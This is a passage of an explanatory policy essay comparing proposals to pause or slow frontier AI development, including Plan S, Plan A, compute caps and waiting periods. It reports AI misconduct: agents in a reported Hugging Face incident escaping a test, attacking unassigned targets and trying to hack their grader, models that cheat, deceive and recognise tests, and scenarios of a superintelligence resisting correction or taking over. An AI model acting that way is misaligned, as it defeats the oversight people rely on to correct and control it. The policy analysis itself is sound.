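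The proposals on transparency respond to gaps in existing law. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks, but according to the Institute for Progress, neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The institute supports provisions of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, that would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, even those involving a model used only by the company's own staff.

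For cyber defence, the institute proposes Operation Patchlight, a three-year national effort to use frontier models to find and repair flaws in open-source software before attackers exploit them. A related project would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of insecure code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. For biodefence, the plan would require companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen their customers. It would also spend $80 million a year testing travellers, wastewater and patients for new pathogens, and stockpile respirators.

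Only two of the 23 recommendations deal with resilience, although each covers many projects. Seven aim to lengthen the American lead. The institute estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, which keeps its models about eight months ahead. It thinks tighter export controls and measures against copying could at best stretch the lead to more than two years and leave time for safety work. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that export controls do much to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Both views can be right, because controls may hold back a rival's largest training runs without stopping someone from running a small, dangerous model.

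### What developers require of themselves

Companies also have their own preparedness rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It is meant to prevent severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the "High" level of capability must have adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level must also have them during development. The framework includes a small conditional pause, since it requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified the safeguards required. An internal group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions.

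GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence of this in August. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI released Astra in September.

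OpenAI has since added requirements at each stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes as an aspiration that these documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. Training now runs offline, and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes alignment tests and close monitoring for models that its own staff use, and adds protection against misuse for released models.

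Anthropic calls its equivalent the Responsible Scaling Policy and describes it as voluntary. The company reviews models before its staff use them, and publishes reports explaining why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown.

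These rules have changed what companies do, as OpenAI's August pause shows. But the companies write the rules themselves and can change them. Three versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and the August report lists new thresholds for automated AI R&D and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision may mean that a company is learning, or that it is moving a limit it was about to reach, and outsiders need access to tell which. OpenAI took a step towards providing that access in November by bringing in assessors from four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

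### Preparing for a system cleverer than its overseers

Supporters of a halt object that nobody can prepare defences against a system cleverer than the people overseeing it. Such a system could recognise tests and behave well in them, then exploit a weakness that no human had thought of. Secure software and stocks of respirators protect against attacks that people can foresee. Toner largely accepts this. Toner writes that people have long experience of criminals using new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves, and that adaptation may not work against such machines. Toner also doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

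Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could still show the risk to be zero. They argue that an organisation will not give an AI system important decisions until the system has proved reliable in less important ones, and that a system without common sense will fail early. Some systems may pretend to be reliable, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI models to help detect deception. A model that escapes detection still has to defeat the security measures that protect against human attackers.

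The Hugging Face attack weakens the argument about gradual trust. OpenAI had not released the models involved or put them in charge of anything important. They did the damage during a test, when unsafe systems are supposed to fail harmlessly. But they got out through ordinary software flaws that better security could have closed, and OpenAI shut them down once it found out. The incident therefore supports investing in defences, though it gives little assurance about a more capable model that hides what it is doing.

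Anthropic's *Risk Report* likewise judges that safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive. It also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

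Other supporters of preparedness answer this objection without denying the danger. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 forum post, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policies may be right, because slowing defensive AI would be especially risky if adversaries kept improving their weapons. The Institute for Progress argues that resilience raises the level of danger at which pacing becomes necessary, and wants the means of pacing ready in case AI reaches that level. Neither answer explains how to defend against a superintelligence, but the institute's comes closest to meeting the objection because it allows for the possibility that preparation will fail.

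That answer is possible because a pause would need many of the same measures. Governments could not supervise a halt without technical staff, reports from inside companies and a record of who owns the chips, all of which the institute proposes. Even by some optimistic measures, it says, barely 50 people work on verification technology. Without better technology, it warns, an international agreement would have to rely on intrusive inspections or shut whole data centres, and "pacing" might mean pausing. OpenAI's shutdown system and its outside assessors could also help to enforce a halt. Other preparedness measures, such as publishing model weights and building data centres, would make a halt harder. Nobody can recall weights once developers publish them, and every new data centre would enlarge the compute overhang that a pause creates.

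## The case for stopping frontier development

If nobody can prepare for an AI system cleverer than the people overseeing it, developers could decline to build one until they know how to control it. The argument for making them wait has four steps:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within a few years.
2. Nobody yet knows how to align such a system, and learning how will probably take many years.
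3. If a misaligned superintelligence took control, people could not undo the mistake.
4. So developers must stop raising frontier capability until they can align what comes next.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They point out that nobody can tell from a model's parameters what its goals are, or adjust the parameters by hand to give it a chosen goal. Easier problems also remain unsolved. People still find prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent this.

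These failures show that current training is unreliable, but not how long a solution would take. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows, and argue that governments should therefore prepare for a halt lasting decades, which they could end early if the problem turned out to be easier. The founder of Resolution, a new research non-profit, is more hopeful about the companies' methods, but told Reed (2026) that although their plans for controlling superintelligence could work, nobody has a strong argument that they will.

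Engineers usually learn from accidents, but they might not get the chance with a superintelligence that had the wrong goals, because it would have reason to stop people from correcting it and be able to do so. Methods that developers had tested only on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a stronger one. Scher and colleagues therefore think that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

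### Where critics leave the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe superintelligence is near. Amodei thinks very powerful AI is near, but that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland replies that even if AI speeds up the research, nobody will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, and that making the risk very small will take many years.

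Much of this disagreement is about whether AI can do the alignment research itself. If it can, a short slowdown might yield decades' worth of work. Scher and colleagues doubt that it can, because an AI strong enough to solve the problem quickly may already be dangerous. Developers would have to align that AI, or at least get honest work out of it, before anyone had solved alignment.

Some people expect AI to go wrong gradually, and they deny that the first serious failure would be final. They can point to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI stopped and learned from, though the models involved were far weaker than a superintelligence.

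Others accept the danger and still reject a halt. The policy writer Anton Leicht would rather vary the speed of development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he calls it a blunder to stop and then resume from a worse position. Amodei also considers the benefits that people would lose by waiting.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the lost benefits could be. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths and a halt delayed it by ten years, the delay would lead to 300 million deaths, or nearly 4% of the people now alive. To save more of them than that, the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by nearly four percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a decade of work would halve it should therefore favour the halt. If the risk is only 2%, even eliminating it would not make up for the delay, unless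 one also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent.

### Plan S

Scher and colleagues also drafted the agreement they want governments to sign, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. The United States and China would run it through an Executive Council and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two stopped, someone else would catch up within a couple of years.

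The agreement would sort new training runs by size:

- above 10^24 FLOP, banned
- between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, allowed with approval and monitoring
- below 10^22 FLOP, unrestricted

These limits are low. GPT-6 Astra used about 940 times the maximum, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building specialised systems such as those for self-driving cars.

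Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24, so a hidden cluster of that size would be too slow to be much use for a banned run. Governments would find and register existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and send inspectors to check what the chips were being used for.

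Limits on compute alone would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations would match GPT-6 Astra after a little over six years (log₃ 940 ≈ 6.2), and eventually people could train dangerous models on home computers. Progress might be slower under a halt, since researchers would have less compute for experiments. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.

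Plan S would ban research towards more capable general AI and research that would make cheating on the halt harder to catch. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to make the halt last. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to follow their work through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Developers doing medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of banned research.

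Members would refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, they would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means, which the proposal does not specify. The halt has no end date. Members might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of success over many years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. They might also require strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project.

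Plan S assumes that frontier AI will keep needing thousands of specialised chips, and that the halt comes before anyone trains a dangerous model. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the plan was technically feasible if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that if a trained model could cause a catastrophe, or do much of the research for its successors, governments would have to control inference as well as training. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cyberattacks, is already in use, so governments adopting Plan S now would have to restrict the model or trust OpenAI's safeguards.

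Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders do not yet want such an agreement, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency. They also admit that a repressive government could abuse the power to register chips and track researchers, but argue that the present race is more dangerous in this respect because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence.

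### Plan A

The AI Futures Project would let AI advance much further before stopping. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario of what the group thinks governments should do instead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it for good.

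In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. Without it, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030. AI keeps improving under supervision until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts, and governments then pause development until 2040. Even this slower progress transforms society, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

Under the plan, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The United States and China also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each can destroy the other's AI chips, but only by exposing its own to destruction. This is meant to deter both from breaking the agreement, much as nuclear weapons deter nuclear attack.

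| | Plan S | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Stops at once | Rises to top-expert level, then stops for five years |
| Computing power | Monitored, with a low limit on training runs | Monitored, but keeps growing |
| AI research | Bans work on more capable general AI | Publishes all of it; regulators ban unsafe methods |
| Main deterrent | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Each side can destroy the other's chips |
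| End of the halt | When alignment methods have proved themselves | 2040 |

Plan A relies on AI to help solve alignment. It would give many people years of access to roughly human-level systems, in the hope that this produces the necessary progress. Each year of Plan A would achieve far more than a year of Plan S if AI at that level can do trustworthy research, but if it is already dangerous, Plan A would create the danger it is supposed to prevent.

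Cheating would also pose different risks under Plan A and a strict halt. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post, one of the plan's authors argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, because the legal AI industry would be so much bigger. Under a strict halt, the author argued, the same project might improve its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold and overtake everyone. A commenter replied that a secret superhuman AI would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could take over huge clusters and a robot workforce.

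The same commenter proposes going further than Plan S by destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the agreement to do this collapsed, the parties would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild before they could race again. The author called this "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", and the team said in another reply that Plan S might be better too. The team is evidently more confident that the race must stop than that Plan A is the best way to stop it.

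Plan A also depends on regulators slowing algorithmic progress, which is harder to see than a data centre. Publishing every discovery should make companies less eager to pay for research their rivals can copy. But Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. The commenter doubted that regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two, because agencies would receive hundreds of complaints and companies would copy a new method before officials had decided whether it was dangerous.

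### Whether Plan A is a bargain anyone would accept

A forum post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's chips but not how they would settle a dispute without doing so. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while they work. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping gives way.

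The critic doubts any government would give its main rival the power to wreck its economy on those terms. Countries sign agreements partly to replace threats with rules. The critic also suspects nobody could simply add the missing rules, because Washington and Beijing would each reject any procedure under which it might lose.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had discussed how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. The author argued that even without one, public research and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why governments would sign.

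The critic's more serious objection was that a country could destroy the chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's did, China could gain by destroying everyone's chips, and American leaders would foresee this before signing. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear trigger, because radar can detect a missile launch, but there is no equivalent for runaway AI, and experts would probably disagree about whether it had begun.

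In the scenario, China signs because it is falling behind and fears losing its power. The critic is not sure that China will fall behind, or that it would see an American lead of about eight months as a threat to its survival. The author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but said that the United States would then have more. But both countries have to sign, and this reply explains only why the one that is behind would do so. The country in the lead would need another motive, such as fear of its own AI.

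The critic also objects that governments could read almost everything people do with AI. By the critic's account, Plan A reserves at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that keep no record of what users ask, but allows up to 100 billion for services without that protection. The author answered that every alternative except Plan S would be worse for privacy, and that Plan A would still work if it allowed far more private use and dropped its ban on new advanced open-weight models. This is a real concession, but nothing in the plan would stop the two governments from dropping the privacy rules later.

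### A pause until the secrets are safe

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI models from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, has proposed a more limited pause. Speaking as a private citizen in a November 2026 podcast (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he argued that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their model weights and research secrets from theft.

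Poor security today can take away the option of slowing down later, when the danger may be much clearer. Suppose a company is using AI to automate its research and discovers that its newest model is deceiving its staff. The company would want to stop and investigate. But if Chinese spies had already stolen the weights, or learned how the company made the model, China could continue from the same point. The company would have lost the lead that allowed it to stop safely, and stopping would no longer keep anyone from building a more dangerous model.

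Christiano thinks this could happen soon. On the current path, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, and the risk of AI taking control in that time nearer to 10% than 1%. He also doubts that current risk assessment and governance would catch the problem in time (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model. China has about a tenth of America's AI computing power, so it could run fewer copies. But stolen algorithms would make all of China's chips more useful, and the company could never take the algorithms back.

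Christiano's pause could end much sooner than Plan S, because companies already know a good deal about security and outsiders can test it. Mowshowitz describes the condition more broadly, as readiness in both security and alignment, which would take far longer to reach. Christiano's proposal also conflicts with Plan A over secrecy. He wants to keep research secret so that a company keeps its lead and can slow down. The AI Futures Project wants to publish it, because nobody should need a lead under an agreement to monitor everyone's chips.

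### The fear that a halt would never end

Some opponents worry more that a halt would last than that it would break down. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances through better chips and growing investment, and that investment depends on momentum. A pause, in this view, would frighten investors and probably cause an "AI winter", leaving only slow improvements in chips to drive progress. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

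Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear strange and compares it to that of a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. Grace also asks why the present generation should take huge risks to stop later ones from making the decision.

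The economics mostly support Grace's position. If chips kept improving at their present rate, the cost of repeating a given training run would fall by 90% in less than six years. Chip progress would slow if demand collapsed, but investors could fund a restart even if they were less enthusiastic than they are today. Politics could be a bigger obstacle. Under Plan S, officials would have to decide that alignment was good enough, and a country that benefited from the halt could keep finding reasons to say it was not.

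Grace also thinks people worry far too much about over-regulation, because stopping AI too much would do little harm compared with stopping it too little. Badly designed rules often slow development by accident, which is roughly what supporters of a halt want. This argument works for rules that only cause delay, but not for rules that drive research to less careful countries or into secret military projects, or that keep safety researchers busy with paperwork. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% would also find the harm from over-regulation harder to dismiss.

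### Pausing before there is an agreement

The AI Futures Project doesn't want to wait until 2029. The immediate pause in AI R&D that Lifland recommends would give the United States time and show China that Washington is serious. American negotiators would try very hard to agree on Plan A, Plan S or something similar. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. They would go as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the United States tried to slow China too.

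Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading developer stop its capability research on its own, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else follows.

Starting with a pause answers the objection that restraint means surrender, since neither proposal requires anyone to stop development while a rival takes over. But the United States would have to negotiate quickly. If its lead is about eight months and China keeps developing at its present speed, six months of talks would use up three-quarters of that lead. China could gain by prolonging the talks, so American officials would have to judge whether it was negotiating seriously or stalling.

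## The case for slowing down without stopping

If the United States leads China by eight months and stops developing frontier AI while China continues, China catches up in eight months. If American developers work at half speed instead, China needs sixteen months, during which the Americans make eight months' worth of normal progress. Both approaches give them eight extra months for safety work. But a slowdown lets them do that work on steadily better models and continue to bring out new products to sell. The chance to learn from better models is central to Amodei's September 2026 argument.

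### Why slow down now

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to justify a pause and compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models cheat, deceive and attack computer systems, so researchers can now study those failures directly.

Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei that developers must slow down. The first was that AI began advancing much faster around the summer, because models increasingly help build their successors. He fears that AI could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had told them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Less serious incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and Amodei thinks every frontier developer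 should act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

Some outside evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the previous year. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, because a company whose researchers work faster also has reason to give them more chips to test their ideas. The estimate uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by about 46%, while doubling both labour and compute doubles the rate of progress. If Tadepalli is right, limiting compute would slow research considerably, even at a company where AI does most of the work.

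Carlsmith had already argued in March that developers need to be able to hold back, as well as to make AI safer and measure how dangerous the next step is. Without the ability to hold back, a good measurement of the danger would be of little use. Carlsmith calls creating this ability "building the brakes", and writes that if opponents admit that humanity could survive some realistic cases only by slowing down, but reject every means of doing so, their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in those cases.

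This argument supports developing the ability to slow down more strongly than it supports slowing down. Carlsmith warns that restraint could concentrate power, let authoritarian states gain ground or provoke a backlash. He thinks these harms might sometimes outweigh the benefits of restraint, even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

Leicht argues that slower AI progress would give defenders and legislators time to react and reduce the need for other rules, which might appeal to people who dislike regulation. If progress is too fast, Leicht expects frightened politicians to respond crudely, such as by closing a lab or banning new models, and perhaps to take over much of the industry. This is a guess about politics, but it gives companies a selfish reason to accept a mild slowdown.

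### Three steps and five principles

The September essay proposed three steps, which need not come in strict order. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators, from groups such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some such agreements raise legal problems. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

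Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and promised them permanent access. OpenAI brought in its own assessors in November. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

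Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a bad tradeoff, because even the standards Anthropic wants others to copy are "woefully inadequate".

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks take supervisors seriously because the government can punish them. An evaluator invited by a company cannot fine it. Karpf adds that Anthropic has not delayed its public share sale despite Amodei's worries, and that the company is currently winning the race its chief executive wants to slow.

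The November essay goes some way towards meeting this objection, because Amodei now asks for legislation. It should contain at least five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
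4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. A new frontier model that is significantly more capable must wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone can use it to improve later models, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
5. The government paces the frontier. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei would let American states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they complied with the rules. Lifland supports the first three elements and agrees that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, whether the company plans to sell it or only use it internally. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure that avoids arbitrary decisions, but Lifland doubts this is possible because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to avoid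 disputed judgements.

Anthropic has taken two steps that slow its own development. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. The second is the pretraining delay announced in November, which will last at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

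### Accounts of what the chips are doing

Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on automated research unless they know what a company's chips are doing. Even a waiting period is worthless if the company can run the new model on chips nobody is watching. For this reason Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to start by publishing audited accounts of their compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe four steps:

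1. The company logs every job, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, and the person or account responsible.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, and AI and human reviewers separate work that could raise capability from work that could not.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects from the work it classed as harmless.
4. An independent auditor checks the accounts.

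A company could cheat by hiding chips or by labelling capability research as something else. Some research improves both safety and capability, so a company can also understate its capability research without lying outright. Dean and Larsen would count all such mixed work as capability research. They admit that their basic method would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company with a limit of 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

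### Limits on compute for research

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring developers to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development at the end of 2025, so it might have to cut capability research by a factor of ten. Raising the customers' share to 100% would turn the slowdown into a pause.

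The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25% of its compute, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. If the company used this compute to make its models more capable, its competitors could copy the improvements, and outsiders would notice blatant cheating. The government would also measure the capability of the newest models and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

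The source of compute for safety research matters because taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time, while taking it from customers does not. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who wants to prevent a catastrophe but faces limits on how much it can reduce service to customers and how long it can delay each capability. In Gan's main example, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Diverting compute from customers to safety early on reduces this to 51%, and the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered it by less than one additional percentage point.

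If this is right, most of the value of pacing might come from the extra safety research and very little from the delay. The percentages depend on assumptions about how much safety a given amount of compute can produce, which nobody has measured. Gan also limits how long a capability can be delayed, so the result does not rule out a large benefit from a slowdown lasting many years.

A simpler rule would cap the share of compute used for capability research. In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean describe an example company that uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% for customers. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by automated research) by about a year.

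Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, 15% of the new total will equal 64% of the original total after log₄(64/15) ≈ 1.05 years. After that, research compute exceeds its old level and keeps growing as fast as before, about a year behind where it would have been without the cap. The formula Tadepalli uses implies that the cap would at first slow software progress to about half its former speed (0.234^0.45 ≈ 0.52), or less if the company also had to run fewer AI researchers.

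To stop research compute from growing at all, governments would have to cap its amount instead of its share. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests, as one possibility, a cap equal to 10% of a company's compute spending at the end of 2026.

Companies might dislike these limits less than other rules, since chips moved from research can serve paying customers. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might make this shift anyway, but thinks such limits are fairly easy to game. For example, a company could let a start-up use its models to do the research, then acquire the results. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) raise this worry in *Analyzing SB 27*, about a California bill with both a compute cap and a waiting period.

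### Waiting periods and age limits

A waiting period restricts which models can do research, regardless of how much compute the company has. The forum user annawang (2026) explains how one might work in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. It sends an auditor a hash of a checkpoint, which is a short code computed from the exact weights that would change if the weights did. The developer can then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the waiting period ends. This period would be 10 days at first, and perhaps 90 later.

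Training would continue during the wait. Stopping training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would pile up unused. The wait would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete it, so a developer could not avoid it by releasing a series of small improvements. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint for one purpose, such as stopping a model that was already causing damage.

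The main loophole is that a company's researchers could use the public version of a model, if the company sells it during the wait, or a competitor's model. Auditors would have to trace where the company's new ideas came from, which is much harder than checking a hash. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also point out that the California bill exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Algorithms improve so quickly that a new model below that limit may do research better than the older, bigger model the rule is meant to make companies use.

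An age limit would make developers wait much longer before using a new model. In their August proposal, Lifland and colleagues suggest that developers use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would also delay the arrival of a model capable enough to sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. Westover suggests a six-month limit, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research.

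In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Romeo Dean (writing as elifland and romeo, 2026) found that a compute cap slows progress immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later. If a company takes six months to develop each model, a two-month wait adds at most a third to that time. If automation cut development to one month, the same wait could triple the time per model. Lifland and Dean narrowly prefer the cap, but would ideally use both.

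### Risk ceilings

Compute and the age of a model are only rough guides to danger. A government could instead cap the risk each company creates, as estimated by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a maximum 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. Even under this cap, a company that ran the maximum risk every month would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year (1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11).

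A ceiling on risk, unlike a compute cap, rewards companies for choosing safer methods. A company could use an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but safer, and go ahead because its risk was low. Companies would even have a reason to agree with each other to use such algorithms. Lifland and colleagues think this system would be ideal if well run, but that it would need more preparation and that an incompetent or malicious government could easily abuse it. A company could also evade the rule without hiding anything, by persuading an assessor that a dangerous model was safe.

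### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has modelled the effect of Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's commitments. Lifland reports these median delays:

| Measure | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI R&D | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
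| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI R&D | About 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The waiting period delays the automation of AI R&D by about its own length, as one would expect if each new model starts its research that much later. It delays the automation of white-collar work by roughly twice that, probably because AI does most of the research by then and the lost time adds up from one model to the next.

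The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep running experiments and improving algorithms. The postponed run will use what they have learned, so it should produce a better model in January than it would have in November. Lifland calls such unused improvements a "software overhang" and warns that rivals could steal them before the developer uses them. The pretraining delay also happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to every new frontier model.

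These figures are very uncertain. Each is the middle of a wide range, and the model can't be checked against real events because AI has not yet taken over all of AI research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. For the longer waiting period, the model assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, though Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models. The 14-day figures assume Anthropic keeps waiting until the end, but it has promised to do so only as an experiment.

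### Whether it is enough

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He first thought Amodei's September essay amounted to slowing to 50 km/h, when the driver ought to stop. After the 14-day promise, he revised the figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). If people lose control of AI after six more generations of models, and nothing happens during each wait, the promise delays the disaster by 6 × 14 = 84 days, and Häggström thinks even this is optimistic. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer waiting period unless its competitors have to do the same.

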